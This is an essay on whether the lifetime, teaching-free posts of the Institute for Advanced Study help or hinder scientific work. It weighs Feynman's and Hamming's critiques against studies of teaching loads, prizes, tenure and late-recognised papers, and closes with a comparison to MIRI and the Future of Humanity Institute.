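The physicist Richard Feynman pitied the Institute's professors. He was a graduate student at Princeton University in the early 1940s, and he thought he could see what a life without duties was doing to them. In *The Dignified Professor* (1985), Feynman and Leighton describe great minds sitting in a lovely house by the woods, with no classes to teach, and getting no ideas. The chapter comes from Feynman's memoir, "Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!", and is probably the best-known attack on the Institute. (The mathematician Richard Hamming made another, but he blamed fame more than isolation.)

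Feynman made three claims:

- Students' questions prompt research. They often ask about something close to a problem that the professor once gave up on, and even elementary material can turn out to have something new in it.
- Experimenters challenge theorists, and the Institute's professors were out of touch with them.
- Teaching makes a professor feel useful when no ideas come. Without it, guilt sets in, and the ideas still don't come.

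Any of these claims could be true without the others. A theorist who needs experimenters may not need undergraduates, and one who only needs to feel useful could referee papers or do charity work.

Feynman was also guessing about what the professors felt. Von Neumann had many ideas in those years, but he was writing his game theory book with Morgenstern and advising the Army, so he had plenty of the outside contact that Feynman thought the professors lacked.

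### The job offer and the wobbling plate

Feynman went to Cornell after the war, exhausted by his work on the atomic bomb and grieving for his wife. He prepared his courses and read the Arabian Nights in the library, but could not start any research. Job offers made him feel worse, because he was sure he would disappoint whoever hired him. Then the Institute invited him to become a professor.

Richard Feynman presents the Institute's offer as a post without teaching, which he says he would never accept. But by his own account, the Institute knew he liked teaching and experiments, and had arranged for him to spend half his time as a professor at Princeton University. He thought the offer was absurd because nobody could live up to it, and he stayed at Cornell. So his refusal is poor evidence that he was protecting his teaching.

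The absurdity cheered Feynman up, and he decided that other people's expectations of him were their mistake. The same day, Robert Wilson, who ran the laboratory at Cornell, told him that he was teaching well and that the university took all the risk when it hired a professor. Feynman resolved to play with physics whether or not it mattered. Within a week he saw someone throw a plate in the cafeteria, noticed that it wobbled as it spun, and worked out the motion for fun. That led him to the motion of electrons, and then back to problems in quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and matter interact. He later won the Nobel Prize for his work on those problems.

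Feynman's story fits poorly as an argument against the Institute, because at Cornell he had students, lectures and a laboratory nearby, and he still felt guilty and had no ideas. He later realized that preparing good lectures had taken far more time than he had noticed. He recovered when he stopped feeling obliged to produce research, which is close to what Flexner wanted for his professors. The story gives the third claim some support, since Wilson could reassure him only because he was teaching well.

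Feynman also got the plate wrong. He remembered it spinning twice for every wobble. In *Feynman's Dining Hall Dynamics* (1989), Chao, a NASA scientist, pointed out that the ratio is the other way round. For a small wobble,

**wobble rate ≈ (C/A) × spin rate**

where C measures how hard it is to spin the plate about its center, like a wheel, and A how hard it is to flip it over. For a thin disk C is twice A, so the plate wobbles twice for every spin. Chao could not tell whether this was a slip of memory or a practical joke.

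The mistake doesn't matter much for physics, but Feynman was recalling events from nearly forty years earlier. The outline of his story is better supported. Freeman Dyson was a graduate student at Cornell in 1947–48, and in *Feynman at Cornell* he remembers Feynman at the height of his powers, furiously trying to complete his theory. Neither man could know what would have happened if Feynman had gone to Princeton. An anecdote like this can show that something is possible and suggest how it works, but not how often it happens. Many physicists have presumably played with problems like Feynman's plate without winning a prize, and their memoirs are harder to find.

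### What teaching does to research

Statistics offer only limited help with the claim about students. *The relationship between research and teaching* (Hattie and Marsh, 1996) combined 58 studies that compared how well academics taught with how well they did research. The average of 498 correlations was 0.06, where 0 means that the two are unrelated and 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly. Squaring 0.06 gives 0.0036, so differences in teaching quality account for less than half a percent of the differences in research.

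A zero correlation between research and teaching quality means that good researchers are about as likely as anyone else to be good teachers, so many people do both well. Some readers concluded from it that universities might as well separate teaching from research, which Hattie and Marsh (2004), in *One Journey to Unravel the Relationship Between Research and Teaching*, call the greatest misinterpretation of their work.

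These correlations also can't settle Feynman's claim that a physicist does better with a class than without one, which is different from saying that better lecturers make better physicists. Everyone in the correlations had some teaching to measure, so none of them was in the position of an Institute professor.

A correlation near zero can also result from two effects that cancel. Marsh had suggested that able people would be good at both teaching and research, but that time spent on one would leave less for the other. In a study of 182 academics at one university, he and Hattie found that those who spent more time teaching did spend less on research (a correlation of −0.33), but ability at one had no significant relation to ability at the other. Even among the academics who agreed with Feynman that teaching helped research, the correlation between teaching and research was close to zero.

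Studies of teaching load address the question more directly. *The Higher-Ed Organizational-Scholar Tension*, a review, reports that most of them linked heavier loads to less research, though one found this only above 11 hours a week. *Crossing the hurdle* (2013) reports no significant drop in publications among researchers who taught more. These studies mostly compare different people, and departments may give lighter loads to their best researchers, which would make teaching look more harmful than it is.

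De Philippis (2021) avoided some of this problem by studying how professors responded to stronger research incentives. They moved effort away from teaching, so the two jobs do compete for time. Feynman called teaching "the greatest pain in the neck in the world" when ideas were coming, but he argued that it made up for this during the longer periods when they were not.

To pay for itself, teaching has to make the remaining hours better. Suppose a professor works 40 hours a week. If teaching takes up a share *t* of the week, each hour of research must become 1/(1 − *t*) times as productive to make up for the loss:

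| Weekly hours of teaching and preparation | Hours left for research | Gain needed per research hour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 5 percent |
| 10 | 30 | 33 percent |
| 20 | 20 | 100 percent |

The first row is roughly what Flexner had in mind in 1931, when he wanted professors to spend an hour or two a week with a few able students. One good question a year might make up for the lost research time. A full load of undergraduate lectures would have to double the value of every remaining research hour, which seems unlikely. Few studies can measure this gain directly, because they count papers per year rather than per hour of research. *The national survey of academic researchers* shows that the professors who publish the most in a year are not always the most productive per hour, since some have more hours for research.

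The effect of students on research seems to depend heavily on the kind of student. In *Research and Teaching in Higher Education*, Epstein and Menis studied Bar-Ilan University in Israel from 2005 to 2008 and found that undergraduates reduced publications while doctoral students increased them. *Crossing the hurdle* similarly reports that academics who supervised more theses published more. But active researchers may attract more doctoral students, so the students may not be the cause of the additional publications.

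A policy change in China provided a better test, and in mathematics, the Institute's best subject. China had sent almost no doctoral students abroad for over a decade when Deng Xiaoping opened the country in 1978. The number of Chinese students earning mathematics doctorates in America rose from 65 in 1980 to 381 in 1990, and they overwhelmingly chose advisors of Chinese ancestry. *Ethnic Complementarities after the Opening of China* (Borjas, Doran and Shen, 2017) compares how those advisors' output changed after the students arrived with how other American advisors' output changed. The advisors who gained students published more. Other advisors in the same departments ended up with fewer students and published less.

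The increase included papers that the advisors wrote alone, so the students did more than add their own labor. This is the best evidence that Feynman was right about students, although departments may also have shifted money toward the advisors who gained them, and the study cannot fully separate the two effects. The gains and losses were about equal, so if Institute professors had taken on doctoral students who would otherwise have worked with someone at Princeton University, American mathematics as a whole might have gained nothing.

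Teaching can also train the teacher. In *Graduate Students' Teaching Experiences Improve Their Methodological Research Skills* (2011), Feldon followed 95 graduate students in the sciences for a year. Each wrote a research proposal in the autumn and revised it by the spring. Those who both taught and did research improved more at framing testable hypotheses and designing experiments, two of the ten skills that raters scored. The students were not assigned to teach at random, but Feldon adjusted for their earlier scores. In *The trade-off between graduate student research and teaching* (2018), Shortlidge and Eddy found that doctoral students in the life sciences who trained in teaching methods did not publish less. Beginners have more to learn from explaining the basics than someone like Weyl did, so an institute should worry more about sheltering its young members from teaching than about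 sheltering its professors.

This suggests that the Institute gave up the most useful kind of teaching when it dropped doctoral students. Its postdocs may do the same job, since they also bring questions and collaborate with professors, but nobody seems to have compared the two groups. The Institute may gain more by sparing its professors committees than lectures. *New Facts and Data about Professors and their Research* (2023) reports that administrative work rises markedly after tenure, while teaching rises much less.

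France has used the Institute's arrangement on a far larger scale through its National Centre for Scientific Research (CNRS), which employs researchers who have no formal teaching duties. Times Higher Education's *CNRS researchers resist call to impose teaching obligations* reports that the economist Dominique Foray wants to end this "institutional anomaly." Foray argues that teaching is what academics owe society in return for their freedom. That could be a good reason to make them teach even if teaching didn't help their research.

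### How two theorists overturned parity

Feynman's claim about experimenters is harder to quantify, but the Institute's most famous result in particle physics is a good test of it. By 1956 physicists had found two particles, the theta and the tau, with the same mass and lifetime as far as anyone could measure. The theta decayed into two lighter particles called pions, and the tau into three. The theta and tau looked like one particle that could decay in two ways.

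Physicists could not accept this because of parity. They assumed that the laws of nature work the same way in a mirror. If so, each of these particles has a parity of +1 or −1, depending on whether its mathematical description keeps or changes its sign on reflection, and the total cannot change in a decay. A pion has parity −1. For a particle without spin, which is what the data suggested, the sums are simple:

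**two pions: (−1) × (−1) = +1**

**three pions: (−1) × (−1) × (−1) = −1**

So the theta and the tau had to be different particles, unless the mirror rule was wrong.

At a conference in Rochester, New York, that April, Feynman asked whether the rule might fail. He was passing on a question from Martin Block, an experimenter who was sharing his room. Yang answered that he and Lee had looked into it without reaching a conclusion. Over the next few weeks they went through the published experiments and found good evidence for the rule in electromagnetism and in the strong force, which holds nuclei together. They found no evidence for it in the weak force, which causes these decays, because none of the many experiments on that force had measured anything that would come out differently in a mirror.

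Yang was a professor at the Institute, but he spent that spring and summer at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island. He met twice a week with Lee, who was at Columbia University in New York. Lee also went upstairs to see Chien-Shiung Wu, a colleague and an expert on beta decay, in which the weak force makes a nucleus emit an electron. In June, Lee and Yang submitted a paper listing experiments that could settle the matter, one of which Wu had already begun to plan.

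She worked with a team at the National Bureau of Standards in Washington that knew how to cool materials to about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero. At that temperature a magnetic field could line up the spins of radioactive cobalt nuclei. The team then counted the electrons coming out at different angles *θ* from the direction of spin:

**number of electrons ∝ 1 + *a* cos *θ***

A mirror reflection combined with a half turn reverses all directions in space. This reverses the electrons' paths but leaves the direction of spin unchanged. If the weak force obeyed the mirror rule, equal numbers of electrons would come out of each end of the nucleus, and *a* would be zero. Wu's team found that more electrons came out opposite to the spin. This asymmetry reversed when they reversed the magnetic field, and it faded as the cobalt warmed up. Within days, a Columbia group confirmed the failure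 of parity with a different particle. Lee and Yang won the Nobel Prize in 1957, but Wu did not share it.

Feynman had bet fifty dollars to one that parity would be conserved, and Wolfgang Pauli also expected it to be. Without an experiment, most of the best judges in the field would have continued to believe this.

Theorists need experimenters, but not necessarily at their own institution. Yang and Lee got their puzzle from other people's data, had published work to search, and could consult an experimenter upstairs from Lee at Columbia. The Institute supplied none of this, but it paid Yang as a professor with no classes to teach, which left him free to go to Brookhaven.

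The astrophysicist John Bahcall stayed in contact with experimenters while at the Institute. In the 1960s he calculated how many neutrinos, particles that pass through almost anything, should reach Earth from the Sun. Raymond Davis, a chemist at Brookhaven, looked for them with a huge tank of cleaning fluid in a South Dakota gold mine and found about a third of the predicted number. Bahcall joined the Institute's faculty in 1971 and spent three decades checking his calculations while others checked the experiment. Detectors in Japan and Canada showed that the prediction and the measurement were both right, because most of the neutrinos change on the way to Earth into types that Davis's tank could not register.

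### String theory

String theorists cannot ask an experimentalist like Wu to test their theory directly. The Institute is one of the world's leading centers for the subject. Its faculty includes Juan Maldacena, Nathan Seiberg and Edward Witten, who proposed M-theory while working there. In most versions of the theory, strings could be observed directly only at energies around 10¹⁹ billion electron volts, about a million billion times what the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva can reach. With the same magnets, a collider that powerful would need a ring roughly 2,500 light-years around.

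Peter Woit's *Not Even Wrong* and Lee Smolin's *The Trouble with Physics*, both published in 2006, made the case against string theory to the public. The theory seems to allow an enormous number of possible universes, often put at 10⁵⁰⁰, with different particles and forces. Critics say that a theory this flexible can fit almost any result. Many string theorists had hoped the Large Hadron Collider would find supersymmetric particles, heavier partners of the known ones. It has not, but this does not rule out the theory, because the partners could be too heavy for the machine to make. Smolin also argued that string theorists decided which young physicists got jobs, so the field could grow without any success in predicting experiments. Feynman had similarly complained in the 1980s that string theorists did not check their ideas.

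Defenders reply that string theory has passed difficult tests of another kind. Gravity follows from the theory without being added as an assumption. In the 1970s Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking argued that a black hole's entropy, a measure of how many ways its contents can be arranged, is a quarter of its surface area in suitable units. In 1996 Andrew Strominger and Cumrun Vafa used string theory to count the arrangements directly for some idealized black holes, and got exactly a quarter.

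Mathematicians have checked the theory's methods too. In 1991 Philip Candelas and three colleagues used string theory to calculate how many curves of a certain kind fit in a particular six-dimensional space, and got 317,206,375. Two Norwegian mathematicians had calculated 2,682,549,425 by computer. They then found a mistake in their program, and after fixing it they got the physicists' number.

Both tests check the theory against real problems, and a merely fashionable theory would probably have failed them. But they check whether the mathematics is consistent, and many consistent theories do not describe our world, and nobody has measured the entropy of a black hole.

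The philosopher Richard Dawid has tried to close the gap by arguing that if many able people have looked for a rival theory and found none, the surviving one is more likely to be true. This is reasonable in principle, but how much it supports string theory depends on how hard people have looked. Far fewer physicists have worked on other approaches to quantum gravity. If a few leading centers mainly hire string theorists, their hiring partly explains the lack of rivals, and the Institute's lifetime posts prolong the effect of such choices.

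The critics have the stronger case about the physical world, and the defenders have the stronger case about whether the work is worthwhile. But the dispute gives little support to Feynman's charge against the Institute in particular. String theorists at Harvard and Stanford have students, lectures and experimenters nearby, and they are no closer to a decisive test, which would require a bigger collider.

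### How theorists find out they are wrong

Mathematicians have less need of experiments because a proof contains everything a reader needs to check it, but somebody still has to check it. In a 2014 essay, Vladimir Voevodsky, the Institute professor behind univalent foundations, described two of his own mistakes. He discovered one of them in 1999–2000, while lecturing at the Institute on a paper he had written several years earlier. His colleague Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. A key lemma turned out to be false, and Voevodsky had to find a way around it.

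Lecturing exposed the first mistake, much as Feynman would have predicted, though the useful listener was another professor and not a student. Voevodsky's other mistake lasted longer. In 1998 the mathematician Carlos Simpson posted an argument that a theorem Voevodsky had published with Mikhail Kapranov was false. Neither side could find the other's error, and Voevodsky believed his proof until 2013. The experience helped persuade him that mathematicians should use computers to check proofs.

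A proof also doesn't show whether the theorem was worth proving. In his 1947 essay "The Mathematician," von Neumann worried that a subject which had drifted far from its empirical sources could break up into a mass of insignificant detail. He thought the cure was fresh ideas from outside. He was then an Institute professor with no duties, building a computer partly to forecast the weather. The Institute's members can supply some of those ideas, but most members are specialists whom the professors picked.

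The criticism that theory suffers without experiments applies in physics wherever data are scarce, because a calculation can be free of errors and still not describe the real universe. It also applies in the social sciences, where a scholar with a persuasive theory and no new evidence may never learn that the theory is false. Engineers learn of their mistakes sooner, because users complain when a machine doesn't work.

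Some theoretical work, including much of agent foundations, falls between these cases. A researcher can prove a theorem about a definition of "goal," but the proof will not show that real systems have goals in that sense. The researcher needs someone who can test the definition on real systems, as Lee needed Wu, and teaching undergraduates would be a poor substitute for that.

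## Do fame and security make scientists less productive

Feynman blamed isolation, but Richard Hamming thought success had hurt the work of the Institute's professors. Hamming had spent thirty years at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone system, and he liked to study what separated great scientists from capable ones. In his 1986 talk *You and Your Research*, he said that the Institute had "ruined more good scientists than any institution has created." He thought they had done superb work before they came and only good work afterward.

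### The little acorns

Hamming's explanation was that famous people can't bring themselves to work on small problems, and that they also end up on committees. Walter Brattain, who shared the 1956 Nobel Prize in Physics for the transistor, told his colleagues, nearly in tears, that he would not let the prize change him. Hamming thought that within weeks Brattain could only work on great problems. Claude Shannon founded information theory, the mathematics of sending messages reliably, and then had no idea how to follow it. Hamming said that such people stop planting little acorns and try to get the whole oak at once.

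The idea that fame can discourage scientists from working on small problems has some merit. Feynman's study of a wobbling plate was a small problem that led to larger work, and he took it up only after he had stopped worrying about what people expected of him.

But Brattain and Shannon both worked at Bell Labs, whose managers hoped for useful results. Shannon spent a year at the Institute, in 1940–41, but he published information theory in 1948. Hamming judged the Institute by comparing scientists' work before and after their time there, and by that test it helped Shannon greatly. The same talk also gives examples of scientists who benefited from success. One was Clogston, a colleague whom Hamming would have fired but whose manager kept him on. Clogston then invented a new kind of cable, gained confidence and had a steady stream of good ideas.

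Hamming made two claims. The first is that fame changes what people work on, which could happen at any employer. The second is that the Institute makes this worse, and his only evidence was a comparison of scientists' work before and after they went there. A short answer on the blog Ribbonfarm makes the same comparison and repeats the charge as an academic joke that the Institute destroys geniuses, though the writer recalls that Einstein and Gödel did some interesting late work on time.

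### Why superb scientists usually become merely good

The Institute appoints people who have already done something extraordinary. That takes both ability and luck, such as choosing a problem just when it has become solvable. Ability tends to last longer than luck, so people chosen for an exceptional result will on average do less exceptional work afterward, even if nothing has harmed them. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

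Suppose someone measures scientists' output in two ten-year periods, in standard deviations above the average. (A standard deviation is a measure of how widely people differ. If output follows a bell curve, about one person in 740 is more than three standard deviations above average.) The best guess about the second period is then

**expected later output = correlation × earlier output**

If the correlation between scientists' performance in the two periods is 0.5, those who were 3 standard deviations above average in the first will on average be 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 standard deviations above average in the second. About one scientist in 15 does that well. So they will have gone from superb to good, as Hamming said, even if the Institute had no effect on them.

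| Correlation between the periods | Expected later output, starting from 3 | How many scientists do that well | Share who match their earlier output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 1 in 5 | 1 percent |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 in 15 | 4 percent |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 1 in 120 | 16 percent |

Real scientific output is more lopsided than a bell curve, so these numbers are only an illustration. But even with a correlation of 0.8, five out of six of these scientists would seem to have declined. The effect also works backward. If Hamming had picked people for superb work in their fifties, their work in their thirties would have looked weaker on average, without their earlier employers being to blame.

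The Institute may still have made its professors less productive. If the correlation were 0.5 and its professors fell from 3 to 0.5, something would probably be harming them. But to conclude that, Hamming would have had to know how far similar scientists fell elsewhere, and he didn't say.

Age makes the comparison even harder. Hamming said in the same talk that most mathematicians and theoretical physicists do their most valued work when young. The Institute's first five professors averaged 45 when the trustees approved them.

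James Evans and three colleagues studied how scientists' work changes over their careers. They distinguish disruptive papers, which make earlier work obsolete, from novel ones, which combine older ideas in new ways. The Jerusalem Post reports that scientists become less likely to produce highly disruptive work as their careers go on. According to Biocompare's *As Scientists Age Disruptive Ideas Fade*, they shift toward novel work instead, and with each year of age they cite papers about a month older.

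Evans suspects that fame speeds this up by making it harder for scientists to move on from their past work. In the University of Chicago's *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*, he compares well-known scholars to aging musicians whose fans only want the hits. This is nearly the opposite of Hamming's explanation, in which famous scientists are always chasing the next great problem.

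### Einstein before and after 1933

Einstein looks like the best example of Hamming's charge. He spent most of his 22 years at the Institute on a unified field theory that never worked. Oppenheimer said Einstein was "wasting his time" and, in private, that he had gone "completely cuckoo" (*String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics*, 2021).

But his work had changed long before he moved:

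| Year | Age | Where he worked | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1905 | 26 | Patent office, Bern | Special relativity, light quanta, Brownian motion |
| 1915 | 36 | Berlin | General relativity |
| 1925 | 45 | Berlin | Prediction of a new state of matter in very cold gases; a new attempt at a unified theory |
| 1935 | 56 | The Institute | The paper with Podolsky and Rosen |
| 1936 | 57 | The Institute | Gravitational lenses |
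| 1938 | 58 | The Institute | How massive bodies move in general relativity, with Infeld and Banesh Hoffmann |

Einstein had already made several attempts at a unified theory by early 1925, when he started on a new mathematical foundation for it, according to the *Introduction to Volume 15 of The Collected Papers of Albert Einstein* (2018). In the next two years, Werner Heisenberg, Erwin Schrödinger and others created modern quantum mechanics. *Einstein and the Kaluza-Klein particle* recounts that after about 1926 Einstein hoped a unified theory would undercut quantum mechanics. In a lecture at Oxford in June 1933, four months before he arrived in Princeton, he presented a result about electrons and protons that turned out to be spurious.

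Einstein had much the same freedom in Berlin as he later had at the Institute. From 1914 the Prussian Academy of Sciences paid him a salary, and he could lecture at the university but did not have to. He finished general relativity and began his search for a unified theory under that arrangement, so the lack of duties can't explain why the first succeeded and the second did not.

Einstein's later work was also better than its reputation. In 1935 he, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen, who were all at the Institute, published an argument that quantum mechanics is incomplete. In their example, two particles interact and fly apart. A physicist can measure the first particle's position and predict the second's position exactly, or measure the first's momentum instead and predict the second's momentum. Nothing done to the first particle should disturb the second, which is far away, so the second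 must have had both a position and a momentum all along. They concluded that quantum mechanics must leave something out, because it never assigns a particle exact values of both.

Niels Bohr replied within months, and most physicists lost interest. In 1964 John Bell found a way to test the idea. If the particles carry ready-made answers and can't influence each other at a distance, there is a limit to how well their measurements can agree. In the version that experimenters usually test, they combine four correlations into a number *S*:

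**ready-made answers: *S* is at most 2**

**quantum mechanics: *S* can reach 2√2, or about 2.83**

Experiments since 1972 have given values above 2, so Einstein was wrong about the ready-made answers. But three physicists won the 2022 Nobel Prize for settling the question his paper raised, and the paired particles he thought absurd are now a basic tool of quantum computing. *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (Ke, Ferrara and colleagues, 2015) uses Einstein's paper as its prime example of work whose importance went unrecognized for decades.

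The note on gravitational lenses had a similar history. Einstein wrote it because an amateur, Rudi Mandl, kept pressing him to, and he doubted that anyone would ever see one star bend another's light into a ring. Astronomers found the first gravitational lens, a galaxy, in 1979 and now use such lenses to measure the masses of galaxies.

This would be a fine record for almost any other physicist in their fifties, but it is far below Einstein's work of 1905 and 1915, and the unified theory took up most of his time. The Institute may have made it easier for him to carry on with it, since nobody there could tell him to stop. But it is hard to imagine a university telling the most famous scientist in the world to work on something else.

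### The Fields Medal

A better test of fame would compare people who became famous with equally good people who didn't. Borjas and Doran (2013), in *Prizes and Productivity*, did this for the Fields Medal. (Both economists also worked on the study of Chinese doctoral students.)

The Fields Medal is useful for studying this question because chance has a lot to do with who wins it. The committee awards at most four medals at a time, and a mathematician can narrowly miss the age limit. Oded Schramm, who transformed part of probability theory, was born about three weeks too early to qualify in 2002. Borjas and Doran compared 47 medallists with 43 contenders who had won other major mathematics prizes and whose early work other mathematicians had cited heavily. Before the age of 40, mathematicians in both groups averaged about 3.4 papers a year.

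The medallists' output then fell compared with that of the contenders:

| Measure | Change for medallists, relative to contenders |
|---|---|
| Papers per year | About 24 percent fewer |
| Chance of publishing anything in a given year | 11.8 percentage points lower |
| Chance of a year in the top 0.5 percent for citations per paper | 15.6 points lower |
| Chance of a year in which nobody cites their papers | 5.3 points higher |

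They also took on slightly fewer students.

Regression to the mean should affect both groups about equally, because their earlier records were so similar. Some of the contenders had won the Abel or Wolf prizes, which usually come late in a career, so Borjas and Doran had partly chosen them for what they did later. That would make the medallists look worse by comparison, but the results were similar when they left out everyone who had won either prize.

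The medallists spent some of their time moving into new fields. Before the medal, about 5 percent of either group's papers were far from the fields in which they had started out. Afterward, the figure rose to 10 percent for the contenders and 25 percent for the medallists, so the medal seems to account for about 15 points of the medallists' increase. At four papers a year, that is 0.15 × 4 = 0.6 papers a year in an unfamiliar field. Each takes about 0.2 years longer to prepare, which uses up 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 years each year, or 12 percent of a medallist's time. Changing fields therefore explains about half of the 24 percent drop. The rest could be committees, travel or more time off.

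Hamming was right, then, that fame changes what people work on, but not all of these mathematicians went looking for big problems. Stephen Smale won the Fields Medal in 1966 after solving a famous problem about shapes in many dimensions. A young physicist later asked what he was working on and was stunned to hear that it was oscillators, such as pendulums and springs, which physics students study early in their training. The medal may have made Smale less worried about looking foolish, and his work on oscillators became part of the foundations of chaos theory.

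David Mumford, another medallist, left geometry to work on the mathematics of vision. The citation counts in the study come from a limited set of journals, mainly in mathematics, so they probably miss much of the influence of work like this.

The study is about fame and provides little evidence about lifetime posts, because nearly everyone in both groups presumably had a secure job. But it suggests that an institute that hires medallists will get less of the work that made them famous, and that they would have slowed down elsewhere too. Most of the medallists on the Institute's faculty already had the medal when they arrived, so Hamming would probably have seen some of them decline even if the Institute had done them no harm.

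### Other prizes

The Nobel Prize in medicine seems to have a similar effect. *Resting on Their Laureates?* (Bhattacharya, Bollyky and colleagues, 2023) compared 140 laureates with scientists of similar age in the same fields who had won the Lasker Award, a less famous prize. In the decade before the Nobel, the laureates published about one paper a year more than the Lasker winners. Ten years after it, they published about one fewer. The laureates also used newer ideas than the Lasker winners before the Nobel and older ideas after it.

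The Lasker study is weaker evidence than the Fields Medal study because the laureates were already ahead before they won, so their output had more room to drop. Bhattacharya and colleagues mention regression to the mean as one of three possible explanations, though they prefer the simplest one, that the prize takes up laureates' time. Many Lasker winners could also still hope for a Nobel, which more than half of those who win the Lasker for basic research go on to receive.

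*Scientific elite revisited* (2020), by another team, found only a brief dip in the impact of laureates' papers. Two years after the prize, impact was lower by 18.1 percent in physics, 13.4 percent in medicine and 4.8 percent in chemistry, but laureates published about as many papers as before. Their impact soon recovered, according to Northwestern University's *Nobel prizewinners have different career patterns than peers* (2020). These figures compare laureates with their own earlier work, so they don't rule out the slower decline relative to Lasker winners.

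Nepomuceno, Bayer and Ioannidis (2023), in *Impact of major awards on the subsequent work of their recipients*, compared citations over equal periods for winners' work from before and after a Nobel Prize or a MacArthur Fellowship, a large grant with no conditions. The economics blog Marginal Revolution reported that winners over 42 tended to receive fewer citations for their later work. Younger winners tended to receive more, but that difference could easily be chance. The study had no comparison group, so the older winners' decline could reflect regression to the mean, age or the award itself.

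### What happens after tenure

The nearest common equivalent to an Institute professorship is tenure at an American university. In *Tenure and research trajectories* (2025), Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues followed 12,611 people in 15 disciplines who got tenure between 2012 and 2015, from five years before tenure to five years after.

In every discipline, researchers' output rose as the tenure decision approached and peaked around the time of tenure. It then stayed near that peak in fields that mostly work in laboratories, such as biology and chemistry, but fell in mathematics, economics, business, sociology and political science. In Physics World's *Tenured scientists in the US slow down and produce less impactful work*, Tripodi suggests that teams and steady funding keep laboratory scientists productive. Professors with students to support and grants to renew still face deadlines after tenure.

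Hardly anyone stopped publishing, and many people more than doubled their output. But in all the disciplines, a smaller share of papers ranked in the top 5 percent for citations in their field and year. The number of such papers generally fell too.

Meanwhile, professors' work became more unusual after tenure. Tripodi and colleagues call a paper novel if it cites combinations of earlier work that rarely appear together. The share of novel papers rose gradually, with no sharp break at the tenure decision. About two-thirds of professors took up at least one new topic, but almost none dropped all their old ones.

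This roughly fits Manso's theory, which predicts that secure people try more unusual things and that more of these fail. The Hughes investigators, who still faced reviews, explored more without losing impact. The comparison is loose, but it is one reason to think that security works better with some later review.

Tripodi and colleagues tried to rule out age as the explanation. The rise in output ended at tenure whether people got it six or fourteen years after their doctorates. Researchers from similar doctoral programs who went to Europe or to government laboratories showed no such break.

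Regression to the mean is harder to rule out. Everyone in the main sample had won tenure, so their universities had picked them for a good record up to that date. Their hits should decline somewhat afterward even if security has no effect on anyone. People may also rush to publish before the tenure decision, leaving fewer papers to publish after it. Tenured professors also get more committee work, which the Institute mostly spares its own professors.

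The evidence on whether changing topics is wise is also mixed. In *The pivot penalty in research*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked at millions of papers and patents and found that the impact of new work drops steeply the further researchers move from what they did before. But among the tenured professors who took up new topics, the papers on those topics had more impact than their later papers on the old ones. These findings can both be true, since those professors had all got far enough with a new topic to publish on it, and many may not have moved very far. The old topics may also have had few good questions left.

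Mathematics, the Institute's main subject, is one of the fields where output fell. A funder who creates lifetime posts for people who work alone with pencil and paper should probably expect fewer papers and fewer quick successes from them. But the Institute usually appoints people who already have secure posts elsewhere, so much of any decline caused by security would have happened before they arrived.

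### Results that take decades to recognize

All of these studies count papers and citations, and the tenure study follows people for only five years after the decision. Such counts can miss work that is recognized late. Ke and colleagues searched 22 million papers for "sleeping beauties," which are rarely cited for years and then cited often.

They draw a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its most-cited year, then add up how far the paper falls below the line each year, giving the gap less weight in years when the paper received several citations. A paper whose citations grow steadily from zero to ten over five years scores 0. One that has none until the fifth year, and then gets ten, scores 2 + 4 + 6 + 8 = 20.

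"Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science" found no clear line between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. Many papers became influential more than 50 years after publication, and one from 1901, by the statistician Karl Pearson, went largely unnoticed for over a century. The most extreme cases were more common in physics, chemistry and mathematics than in other fields.

A few major results could make up for lower output among scientists with lifetime posts. Suppose a mathematician would normally write three papers a year for 30 years, or 90 in all. A 24 percent drop would mean about 22 fewer papers. If the freedom that caused the drop also raised by five percentage points the chance of a result worth 440 ordinary papers, the expected gain would be 0.05 × 440 = 22 papers, about equal to the loss.

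None of these studies could detect such a gain. Five percent of the 47 Fields medallists is about two people, too few to distinguish from chance. The same share of the 12,611 tenured professors is about 630, which would be enough, but identifying them may take until the 2060s.

Professors who have produced nothing of note can also use this argument as an excuse, because they can always say that the value of their work has not been recognized yet. Most papers that are rarely cited are not sleeping beauties, and Ke and colleagues can identify the exceptions only after other researchers start citing them often.

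## Two institutes that gave AI risk theorists similar freedom

Two organizations have used parts of the Institute's arrangement to support theoretical work on AI risk. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, California, employed a small agent-foundations team until June 2024. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), at Oxford, studied AI along with other threats to humanity's future. It closed in April 2024, after 19 years.

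Neither was a copy of the Institute for Advanced Study:

| Part of the model | The Institute | MIRI's agent-foundations team | FHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure pay | Lifetime posts, backed by an endowment | Salaries, backed by donations and a few years of reserves | Contracts of two or three years |
| Free choice of topic | Complete for professors | Wide, within a field the leaders chose | Limited by grants at first, wide later |
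| No teaching | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Visitors | About 200 members a year | Workshops and short stays | Interns, summer fellows and academic visitors |
| Independence | Its own trustees and money | Its own nonprofit, but the team answered to MIRI's leaders | Part of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy |

The biggest difference is in the first row. Researchers at both places had few duties, but somebody else could end their jobs.

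### How MIRI employed its theorists

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. In a January 2024 strategy update, MIRI recalls that its founders originally wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. Yudkowsky then decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to the alignment problem. From 2013 its main focus was agent foundations.

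The researchers were salaried staff of a nonprofit. MIRI (2018) told donors that researchers' salaries made up most of its budget, and that it tried to raise enough each year to pay for the next. An employee answering questions about MIRI's (2025) appeal to donors said that MIRI looks for donors who will fund a range of experiments without a promised product. So the team had no deliverables in the usual sense, but it depended on leaders and donors continuing to believe in its work.

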